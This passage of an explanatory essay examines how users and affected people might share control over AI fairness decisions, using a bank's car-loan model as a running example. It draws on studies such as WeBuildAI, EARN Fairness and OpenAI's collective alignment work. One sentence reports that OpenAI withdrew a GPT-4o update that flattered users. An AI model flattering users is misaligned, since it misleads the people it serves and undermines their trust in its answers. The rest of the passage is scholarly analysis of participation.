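Giving affected people a say requires deciding who counts as affected, which political theorists call the boundary problem. A broad principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. For a car loan model, this covers applicants, their families, the savers whose money the bank lends and the staff of the local car dealer. A narrower principle includes only the people a decision binds. The bank's decision binds the applicant but not the dealer's staff, so the staff would have no say.

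The broad principle is also circular. Whether self-employed people are affected depends on whether the new model will treat irregular income differently, which the participants may be supposed to decide. The bank could include everyone whom any realistic option would affect, but the group would then grow as the bank considered more options.

Maas and Moreno Inglés think that who should participate depends on the system. A medical tool affects fewer people than a system used throughout a government, which affects fewer than ChatGPT. They favour involving representative groups instead of everybody. They point out that developers usually decide which people are "relevant", so making that decision is part of the power that participation is supposed to share.

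These difficulties don't defeat the argument, since democracies also disagree about whether foreign residents or sixteen-year-olds should vote, and still hold elections. A more immediate problem in lending is that a feedback button in a bank's app mostly reaches customers the bank accepted, while every sensible principle for deciding who gets a say includes rejected applicants. People who never applied because they expected a refusal won't see the button at all, so a bank that relied on it would hear least from those with the best claim to a say.

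### The risk of exploiting participants

Even people with a clear claim to a say may lose by taking part. Wielinga and Buijsman take up the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's account of how institutions can exploit the knowledge of marginalised people while appearing to include them. A committee of benefit claimants might spend months explaining what is wrong with a fraud-detection system, and their work might mainly help the agency introduce it with fewer complaints. Organisers might also invite people to testify and then dismiss them as unreliable. An institution left ignorant by earlier exclusion may keep asking members of the excluded group to fill the gaps in its knowledge. Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings have ramps.

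Sometimes the institution's standards make the testimony useless. Pohlhaus gives the example of people of colour who must prove, for each slight they describe, that it wasn't a misunderstanding. A loan applicant would be in the same position if a bank asked her to report unfair decisions and then demanded statistical evidence that only the bank had.

Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, recording what they say so that anyone can check whether it had an effect, and letting them choose which issues to discuss. They also suggest involving people more in decisions about whether and how to use a system than in designing it, because this gives them more control for less work. They admit that some pressure to take part will remain. Someone who depends on an agency for her income may not feel free to decline its invitation, and if she does decline, the system may harm people like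 her.

Paying participants makes taking part more like an ordinary job, as Wielinga and Buijsman intend, and fair pay prevents one kind of exploitation. But pay doesn't give participants any authority, just as it doesn't give hired raters control over a chatbot.

### From a thumbs-up to a veto

The claim that feedback would give users some control is the weakest part of the argument. Feedback can change a model without giving the user control over the change, just as a patient's temperature influences a doctor's treatment without letting the patient direct it. A person has control only if she knows roughly what her action will do, its effect goes in the direction she intends, and others cannot cancel it whenever they like.

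The loan experiments mostly failed this test. An "unfair" mark could push the model away from what the user wanted, and the sliders in Taka's studies didn't do what the screen suggested. In the second of those studies, participants could see and undo the effect of their feedback on their own copy of the model. This comes closer to control, but that copy didn't affect any real loans.

Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) is a common way to rank forms of involvement. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and Arnstein regarded consultation without power as tokenism. The table below applies the same idea to a bank's loan model. The entries are typical cases, and a bank could run any of these processes better or worse.

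| Form of input | Who chooses the question | Who sees the overall result | What happens if the bank disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or "unfair" button | The bank | The bank | It ignores the answers |
| Survey | The bank | The bank, unless it publishes the answers | It ignores the answers |
| Consultation with a panel | Mostly the bank, though members can raise other matters | The panel, and often the public | It may have to give reasons |
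| Seats on the committee that approves the model | The whole committee | The committee | It has to persuade or outvote the users' members |
| Binding vote | Whoever writes the ballot | Everyone | The vote stands |
| Veto | Usually the bank, which proposes a model | Everyone | It can't use the model |

A method's name is a poor guide to its place in this ranking. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) puts citizens' juries, in which a small group of the public studies an issue and gives a verdict, among the methods that give citizens power. But a company can ignore a jury's report. Nobody had to adopt the proposals made by the People's Panel on AI, so it had influence only to the extent that it persuaded people.

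Deciding what people vote on can matter as much as letting them vote. Suppose a bank lets its customers choose between two models with disparate impact ratios of 0.78 and 0.80 for foreigners, and promises to use the winner. If both models penalise people with less than five years of domestic records, the customers can't vote against that rule, however many of them dislike it. Taka's second study had a similar limit, because the screen showed no metric for the participants' most popular idea of fairness.

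A binding vote also gives control to the users as a group, which may not include much control for the people with most at stake. If 200 of a bank's 10,000 customers are recent immigrants, they have 2% of the votes on whether to reward long-standing customers. The vote would take power from the bank's experts and give it to the other 9,800 customers, and the immigrants might be no freer than before. (The next section deals with ways of combining judgements.)

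A veto protects a small group better, but it can only block proposals. Rejected applicants who block a flawed model may get a worse one, or a loan officer with prejudices of his own. If older customers held the veto, they could use it to block changes to a rule that favours them. Still, Maas and Moreno Inglés consider the option to refuse a system altogether necessary for real control, and note that organisers often leave it out, so people can only choose between versions of the system.

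Weak forms of input can become stronger when there is pressure from outside the process. Within days, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, after users had complained publicly. Those users had no vote, but they could embarrass the company and switch to another chatbot. A thumbs-down has no such pressure behind it if the user can neither switch nor complain publicly.

#### Access and ratings

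Technology companies often use "democratising AI" to mean something other than giving people control over it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separate four senses of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. A free chatbot widens use but gives its users no say in the rules it follows. Democracy is about much more than access, according to an essay on New Global Politics, because it also involves a fair and equal way of deciding matters of public concern. Lin calls it "democracy washing" when calling a measure democratic discourages people from looking closely at what it does.

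Training a chatbot on many people's ratings isn't democratic in itself either. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish choosing the standards for an AI system from the technical work of building them in. RLHF is a way of doing the technical work, and it works equally well whether the standards come from a company's experts or the public. If a company writes the instructions for raters, selects the questions and decides how much the ratings count, it can use a million ratings to train the chatbot to follow a policy that none of the raters chose.

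### Public input at AI companies

Between September 2022 and January 2023, just before and after ChatGPT appeared, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts about how the companies were using participation. The interviewees generally approved of public participation but could describe few examples. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders about a product, usually specialists rather than members of the public. The researchers concluded that participants got no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

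One interviewee at a large company recalled a project that had enough funding, but said the money created pressure to get the right result, including an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others said that participation was expensive, that no team was clearly responsible for it, and that companies had little reason to publish what they learned. Twelve interviews can't establish how common these problems were. But the researchers had mostly recruited people with a known interest in the subject, so other staff had probably seen even less participation.

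The interviews also suggest that consulting people works better for a loan model than for a chatbot. Interviewees who worked on specific products found that people gave clearer feedback when they knew what the system was for. A discussion of AI models in general lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result.

OpenAI later called for "democratic inputs" on how its models should behave, and Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to seek public input on the same question. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) says that both efforts take the meaning of democracy more seriously than most research that uses the word, but criticises them for not examining questions of power and control.

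OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise than those the interviewees remembered. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. To compare their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the document's principles.

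People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from the method, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Who has control becomes clear when the public and OpenAI disagree. Even perfect agreement would not show that the public had control, since a benevolent dictator can also share his subjects' opinions.

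OpenAI decided how to settle the disagreements. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, and the company's internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reasons had some merit. Someone who ranks answers to one request may not consider what would happen if thousands of people used the same permission for political manipulation. But participants had no chance to hear this reason and respond. OpenAI chose the requests, did not ask participants to read the whole Model Spec, and did not check the final proposals with them. It acknowledges that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

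In the ranking above, this was a survey with some features of a consultation. It was more open than the projects in the 2022 interviews, because OpenAI published the data and reported that it had rejected some proposals. Outsiders can use the data to judge whether the company took the responses into account, but they can't require it to do so.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) shows a similar division of authority. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from different parts of the company approves the final text. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. It also says that publishing the document lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault. This is a good reason to publish it, and it makes OpenAI's power easier to criticise. Other developers can adapt the text, which OpenAI put in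 the public domain in an earlier release, but only OpenAI can change the rules for ChatGPT.

Users directly control some aspects of their own conversations. The March account distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults such as tone, length and point of view, which a user can change by asking. Changing a default gives a user more control than a thumbs-up does, and it needs no vote because one person's choice of tone doesn't impose anything on others. Borrowers can't have the same control over loan decisions, because a bank would have no rules if each applicant could choose her own.

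### Better experts or more control

Much of the case against leaving fairness to experts is evidence that experts are biased, narrow or careless. Even if all of it is true, it supports user control only if users would do better, or if the objection is about something other than the quality of decisions. Otherwise, the experts' work can be improved without giving users control. When doctors misdiagnose women, the usual response is to train doctors better, recruit more women and investigate mistakes, not to have patients vote on diagnoses. A bank could likewise hire people who have been refused credit, pay an independent auditor and test its model on more than three attributes.

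Knowledge that only affected people have is a reason to consult them, and perhaps to recruit them, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them a vote. Consulting them should involve more than a feedback button, because they need to be able to raise things the bank hasn't thought to ask about.

Experts can even take moral disagreement into account without consulting anyone. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The expert estimates how likely each moral view is to be right, scores every option by each view, and picks the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose a bank's expert is 60% confident that fairness means equal error rates and 40% confident that it means equal approval rates, and scores the three loan policies from the earlier example out of 10:

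| Loans approved | Score if equal errors matter | Score if equal approval matters | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 men, 45 women | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 60 men, 48 women | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 60 men, 60 women | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |

The expert would choose the compromise in the middle row. This is more thoughtful than copying a metric from the last project, but the expert supplied every number. An applicant who put the chances at 40% and 60% would choose the bottom row, which would score 8.0 against 7.2 for the middle row, but has no way to influence the decision.

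The objection from domination therefore remains however good the experts are, because the people affected still have no control over them. According to Stone's summary, Sean Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* also argues that even rule by the most knowledgeable would deny people the opportunity for collective moral achievement. If that is right, people lose something when others solve their moral problems for them, however good the solution. This argument is stronger for a country deciding what to count as discrimination than for customers rating a bank's loan decisions.

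But users don't have to choose the metric themselves to escape domination. On Pettit's view, what matters is that the powerful can't act as they please, and a regulator or court can ensure that if it is independent of the bank and answers to the public. Himmelreich wants something close to this. Maas and Moreno Inglés would combine such oversight with participation, through what they call "participation teeth". The law would require an independent person on each design team to advise on whom to invite and check that developers take participants' views seriously. Developers would have to publish the input they received and what they did with it, and participants could contest the result.

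Steingrüber and Baum also suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone. In one arrangement they describe, the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any that are missing or veto some. They leave open when each side should have the last word, but control depends on this, because the public has only been consulted if the bank's own experts hold the veto.

For the woman who was refused a car loan, the most useful form of control may be the right to complain to an independent body that has to investigate and can order the bank to change its model. She would not have to give an opinion on a fairness metric, and the bank could not ignore her complaint as it could if she pressed an "unfair" button in its own app.

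## Pooling, checking and discussing users' judgements

A complaints body could investigate the rejected woman's case individually, but a bank that retrains its model on feedback has to combine thousands of conflicting judgements, some from prejudiced or confused users. The combined result can be much better than a typical judgement, or just as bad if users make the same mistakes.

### When errors cancel out

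Suppose users look at applications like hers and estimate what share of such applicants would repay. Each estimate equals the true share, plus a bias *b* that the users have in common, plus the user's own error. These personal errors average zero and have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the bank averages the estimates of *n* users, the expected squared error of the average is

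*b*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Only the term divided by *n* shrinks as more people take part. The table gives the expected squared error when users overestimate repayment by 10 percentage points on average (*b* = 0.1) and their personal errors have a standard deviation of 30 points (σ = 0.3).

| Users | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
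| 100 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.028 |

If users' personal errors are independent, averaging a hundred users' judgements instead of relying on one cuts the squared error from 0.10 to 0.011, so the typical error falls from about 32 percentage points to 10. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the shared bias, which contributes 0.01 however many users the bank asks. If the personal errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of users reduces them no further than averaging five users with independent errors would.

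One very prejudiced user has little effect on an average. If one user in a hundred is wrong by 50 points, the average moves by half a point. A mild prejudice that nearly everyone shares distorts the average more, while prejudices in opposite directions offset each other. If 80 of 100 users overestimate by 10 points and 20 underestimate by 10, the average is 6 points too high, and with 50 of each the errors would cancel out. Once a bank has a few hundred similar users, it gains more by recruiting people unlike them than by recruiting more of the same.

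The loan studies only partly fit this pattern. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, the pooled model did better than most personalised models on age and marital status, but in the second it did worse on age. This may be because retraining adds users' labels together instead of averaging them, so a tendency too weak to change one person's model much can change a model trained on everyone's feedback.

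The standard result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If people vote independently and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

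Voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on eight files out of ten, but a misleading chart lowers this to 20% on the other two. Their average accuracy is 60%, and if they erred independently across all ten files, a majority vote of 101 people would be right about 98% of the time. But because the chart misleads most of them on the same two files, the majority is almost always wrong on those and almost always right on the other eight, so its overall accuracy is about 80%. A better chart would raise that figure, but adding voters would not.

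### Evidence or a claim to be heard

Both results assume there is a correct answer. A jury is trying to find out whether someone committed a crime, and the users in the first example were estimating a repayment rate. Whether a bank should reward long-standing customers may also have a correct answer, but the bank's records don't contain it. So nobody can check whether users are right more than half the time, and the theorem's implications reverse if they aren't.

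Treating feedback purely as evidence can also hide the objections of the people a rule hurts. Suppose a bank requires five years of domestic records. Ninety long-standing customers rate the rule 6 out of 7 for fairness, while ten recent immigrants, the only people in the group it has hurt, rate it 1. The average is 5.5, so the bank could announce that its customers find the rule fair. A routine check for outliers might even delete the ten low ratings.

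The immigrants' low ratings are evidence of how the rule treats newcomers, and on that question they deserve more weight than the other 90. They are also claims that should be answered with a reason or a remedy, which averaging the ratings can't provide. Similarly, a landlord doesn't average one tenant's report of a broken boiler with the satisfaction of nineteen neighbours whose heating works, because the neighbours' answers are about other flats. The landlord also owes the tenant a response, even if an engineer has already reported the fault.

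Users who deserve a hearing can still be mistaken, and the bank doesn't have to do what they ask. It could pool users' answers to factual questions but report fairness ratings separately for each group, and explain why when it keeps a rule that one group rejects. However, results for small groups are unstable. In a group of ten, one person who changes a rating from 1 to 7 raises the average by 0.6 points.

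### A food charity's algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to combine such views in a working algorithm. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

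Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other factors. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The 15 who completed every stage compared the software's model with their own rule and chose the one that better represented them. Ten chose the software's model, and five chose their own rule.

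These personal models then rank the possible recipients of each donation, and the Borda rule, a voting method, combines the rankings. With *m* options, an option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while two models rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The shelter gets 6 points, the pantry 7 and the school 2. The pantry wins because every model ranks it first or second, even though a majority rank the shelter first.

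All but one participant thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff members, so each one's model had about 15 votes out of 100. The models of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3 each.

In a test on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm distributed food more evenly than the staff had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The test shows that a participatory algorithm can work well, but not that participation was the reason, because Lee and colleagues compared it only with the staff's decisions and random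 choice, not with an algorithm designed by experts alone. When the paper appeared, the charity had not yet used the algorithm for live donations. Staff were to choose the recipient from a list of twelve.

The people who ate the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. That is defensible if the aim is to collect knowledge about deliveries, but it leaves out those with most at stake if the aim is to hear from the people affected.

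*WeBuildAI* remains a model for newer proposals. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests Borda voting as one way to govern AI systems built from parts that different people contribute. In the paper's experiments, however, the researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally.

### Showing users what their feedback does

People often discover what they think by seeing the consequences of their judgements. One volunteer in the food study noticed, when writing a rule, that they had favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others, and decided that size shouldn't matter. In *EARN Fairness*, a study of credit ratings, 18 lay people used a tool that let them change a rating and see how the fairness metrics changed. Eight of them praised the live updates, but eight found the tool mentally demanding.

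However, the display has to show the effect of pooling users' feedback. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, people saw only their own copy of the loan model. A bank could show users the pooled result before adopting it, along with the number of people in each group who would gain or lose a loan.

Whoever designs the display influences the feedback. A user who sees only the disparate impact ratio may start trying to raise it, whatever she originally thought was unfair. The way the question is asked also affects the feedback. One employee of the food charity gave most weight to travel time when comparing pairs of recipients, but to poverty and income when writing a general rule. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to how she worked in practice, although the one based on her rule was closer to her ideals.

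Seeing the effects of their feedback also makes it easier for users to cheat. Lee and colleagues thought manipulation unlikely in their system, because each personal model votes on many unpredictable donations and users can't tell which answers would benefit them. But a loan applicant who saw the effects live could keep changing her feedback until the model approved people like her.

### Screening out harmful feedback

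A bank might instead discard any feedback that makes its model worse. In the online loan study by Nakao and colleagues, keeping only the feedback that raised the disparate impact ratio for foreigners would lift the average ratio from 0.77 to 0.91. But this improvement is guaranteed, because the same ratio is used to select the feedback and to judge the result. A better test would apply the selected weights to new applications.

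The screen could also exclude people for having a different idea of fairness. The user in the earlier example objected to approving women who would default. A screen based on the disparate impact ratio would remove her feedback, but one based on the average odds difference would keep it. Critics can fairly say that this lets the experts who pick the metric for "harmful" feedback decide alone what counts as fair again, since only feedback that suits the metric reaches the model. A bank that has already decided to raise the ratio could adjust the model itself without asking users.

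The charge is weaker against screens that test for effort. In a study of public choices about AI design, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, excluded 83 of 3,315 responses because people had answered in under two seconds, a test that doesn't depend on their opinions. *WeBuildAI* suggests two other signs of care: how long people spend on their models, and how well the models predict their choices. The second can depend on people's opinions, because the learned models assumed that each factor always counts in the same direction. Somebody who consistently preferred medium-sized organisations, as some of the charity's staff did, could therefore look careless.

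Screening the content of people's views is harder to justify. *WeBuildAI* considers limiting participation to what philosophers call public reason, roughly the principles that everyone could accept, but leaves open who would set the limits. The researchers had already applied a mild screen by hiding each organisation's type and address, because these might hint at the race, gender or age of its clients and prompt biased answers. This may well have prevented some prejudice. But one of the recipient organisations was an animal shelter, and a participant who thought people should be fed before animals couldn't build that into a model.

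The legal minimum is a better screen, because a legislature set it and users can read it. The bank would apply it to the retrained model, not to individual users, so no user would lose her say on telephones because of her views on foreigners. However, rejecting a whole model can throw away good feedback with the bad, and the bank may have to retrain several times to find a version that passes.

If the bank wants a stricter standard than the law requires, it could ask users to agree on one before it collects any feedback, when nobody knows whose answers the standard would exclude. Experts would still have to explain the options and organise the choice, which would give them some influence over the result, but much less than if they chose a metric privately after seeing the answers.

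### Checking comprehension

Verheyden and colleagues recommend putting short questions into fairness tools. For instance, a tool could ask whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's result got worse, and explain the answer to anyone who got it wrong. These questions would add to users' work, though, and 22 of the 70 participants in their study already reported feeling overwhelmed.

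Their other, more controversial proposal is that when researchers combine people's preferences into a shared policy, they should give more weight to those who show that they understand the metrics. Verheyden and colleagues worry that a confident person who has misunderstood a metric could lead a whole group to the wrong conclusion.

A sound mathematical argument supports unequal weights for factual questions. If voters make independent errors and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate method gives a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, an ordinary voter who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who is guessing gets 0. The expert's vote counts more than five times as much as an ordinary voter's, but enough ordinary voters can still outvote the expert.

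However, these weights have to reflect accuracy on the question being asked. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, test scores did not predict who would identify the worst-off group, so weighting people by those scores would not clearly have helped with that task. The researchers suspect that understanding matters more for harder tasks, such as trading one metric off against another, but they have not tested this.

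### Equal say or more say for the competent

Philosophers have long debated the same proposal for elections. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might give extra votes to people who pass a test. He argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently. A defendant, for example, could rightly object to a jury that had ignored or misunderstood the evidence. The argument applies well to retraining, where a user who misreads a slider may cause a stranger to be denied a loan.

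David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know more than others about what should be done, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule, just as being right about your diet doesn't give your neighbour authority over what you eat. On his view, authority over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who counts as wise. He adds that a test of knowledge might select people whose hidden bias does more harm than their knowledge does good.

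Weighting votes by test scores could give less educated people less say. In one of the surveys by Saha and colleagues, graduates outscored people who had not finished high school. If a bank weighted votes by scores of, say, 60% and 46%, the vote of a person in the less educated group would count about three quarters as much as a graduate's. The graduate may understand the disparate impact ratio better but know less about living on irregular wages, which the test doesn't measure.

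Brennan has suggested a way round this problem. Officials would record everyone's opinions, backgrounds and test scores, then estimate what the same population would choose if it were well informed. Poor people and immigrants would keep their share of influence, and only the effect of ignorance would disappear. For a bank with 200 recent immigrants among its customers, the estimate could be very unreliable. If six of them passed the test, it would rest largely on those six, or on the assumption that information changes immigrants' opinions in the same way as everyone else's. The bank would also be using the estimate in place of the opinions of immigrants who disagreed with it.

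People sometimes choose to have unequal votes. Participants in the food study gave the charity's staff the most votes because they thought the staff knew the whole operation best. Estlund's objection is weaker when those with less power have agreed to the arrangement. But the staff helped decide how to divide the votes, and the people who depended on the food had no chance to agree or refuse.

Weighting by competence is easiest to defend for questions whose answers the bank can check, such as whether approval rates differ between men and women. But the bank can calculate those answers without a vote. A comprehension score covers only part of what someone needs to know to judge whether the difference is acceptable. Explaining the metrics to everyone and then counting votes equally would meet much of Brennan's concern, but not all of it, because some people would still misunderstand the metrics,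 and other people's loans would depend on their votes.

### Negotiating a metric

A bank could ask users to talk until they agree instead of counting their votes. *EARN Fairness* tested this with the same 18 people. Each first spent an hour alone with a researcher, learned about eight metrics and ranked three of them. The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to agree unanimously on a standard. One person did not turn up. All three teams reached agreement, so none needed the vote the researchers had planned as a fallback.

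| Team | How it worked | Main difficulty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voted to eliminate the less popular metrics | Split three to three over the last two | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness |
| 2 | Each member defended a ranking | Nobody changed their mind, and votes were not unanimous | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
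| 3 | Held a debate | A few members dominated | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

All three teams combined a fairness metric for groups with at least one for individuals. Experts often use fewer metrics. *I think this is fair* reports that nearly half of existing studies on reducing unfairness in models rely on only one.

After discussion, every team kept counterfactual fairness, which a bank would have dropped if it had picked one metric by counting preferences. If each participant's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1, conditional statistical parity, which compares groups among people with similar savings or jobs, wins easily with 36 points. Consistency gets 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. One member of the first team also explained how two of the metrics could work together. The bank would use conditional statistical parity for the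 model as a whole, and if someone complained, it would use counterfactual fairness to judge that person a second time. Without using the terms, this participant had separated feedback that the bank can pool from claims that it needs to consider individually.

Adding metrics together is also the easiest way to meet a requirement for unanimity, because nobody has to give anything up. The teams did not have to build a model that met their agreements. Suppose a model ignores gender, as counterfactual fairness in its simple form requires, but still approves fewer women than men with the same savings because the women have had shorter careers. The team would have to decide how much of that gap to accept, or stop the model from using length of employment. Two teams ranked the group comparison first and one ranked it second, so they might well have resolved the conflict differently.

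Negotiation has other drawbacks. The first team dropped its members' less popular choices early on, and in the third team, some people spoke far more than others. A quiet participant with an unusual complaint may do worse in such a meeting than in an anonymous survey. Teams of six also can't represent a bank's customers. *EARN Fairness* suggests that larger groups could choose representatives, which would save time but give most users only an indirect say.

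### Asking a larger public

Simson and colleagues reached more people by asking simpler questions. They recruited 517 participants, mostly through a music website, using a game where people guessed whether AI had composed a song. Participants then considered up to eight decisions about a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. These included whether to leave any racial groups out of the training data, whether the model should use race or sex, and whether to use a simple or more complex model.

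Experts do not always handle such decisions well. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS crime data, which found that 38 had left out some racial or other protected groups, sometimes just to simplify the analysis. They report that participants' choices can be better than these common practices. They propose using public input to rule out options that a large majority finds unacceptable and leaving the remaining choices to developers.

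This can rule out most of the possible models at once. Four of the decisions together allow 16,352 different models, mainly because there are 511 ways to include at least one of nine racial and ethnic groups. If the public insists on including all nine, only 32 models remain. Developers could then compare those 32 on accuracy and other technical grounds, and participants would not need to understand how the models work.

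For each decision, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand the description. This is only mildly encouraging, since people who feel they understand fairness metrics often don't. Many also skipped questions or preferred not to answer. The participants came from around the world, and most had probably never depended on American public health insurance, so the study is better evidence of the public's principles than of the claims of those affected.

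In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people without specialist training to audit 13 government systems from written scenarios. The participants' risk ratings were in line with experts' ratings. They also applied their values fairly consistently across the systems while considering the details of each case. This is good evidence that lay judgements are not mostly noise, although lay people and experts could share the same mistakes.

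The instructions may have added a bias shared by all 110 participants. To show them how to audit a system, the researchers introduced Eric, a fictional, compassionate social worker who considers how an algorithm might affect disadvantaged people. An example like this helps beginners, but it could also skew their answers in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove the effect. Giving half of the participants a different guide, such as a fraud investigator, would show how much Eric influenced the answers.

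Jackson and colleagues also found that participants who recognised a bias did not always make it a priority when asked what the designers should work on. A bank that asked only whether its model was biased could overestimate how urgently users wanted a change, while one that asked only for priorities could miss a bias they had noticed. Asking both questions takes more of users' time, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". Users with the least time may give up first.
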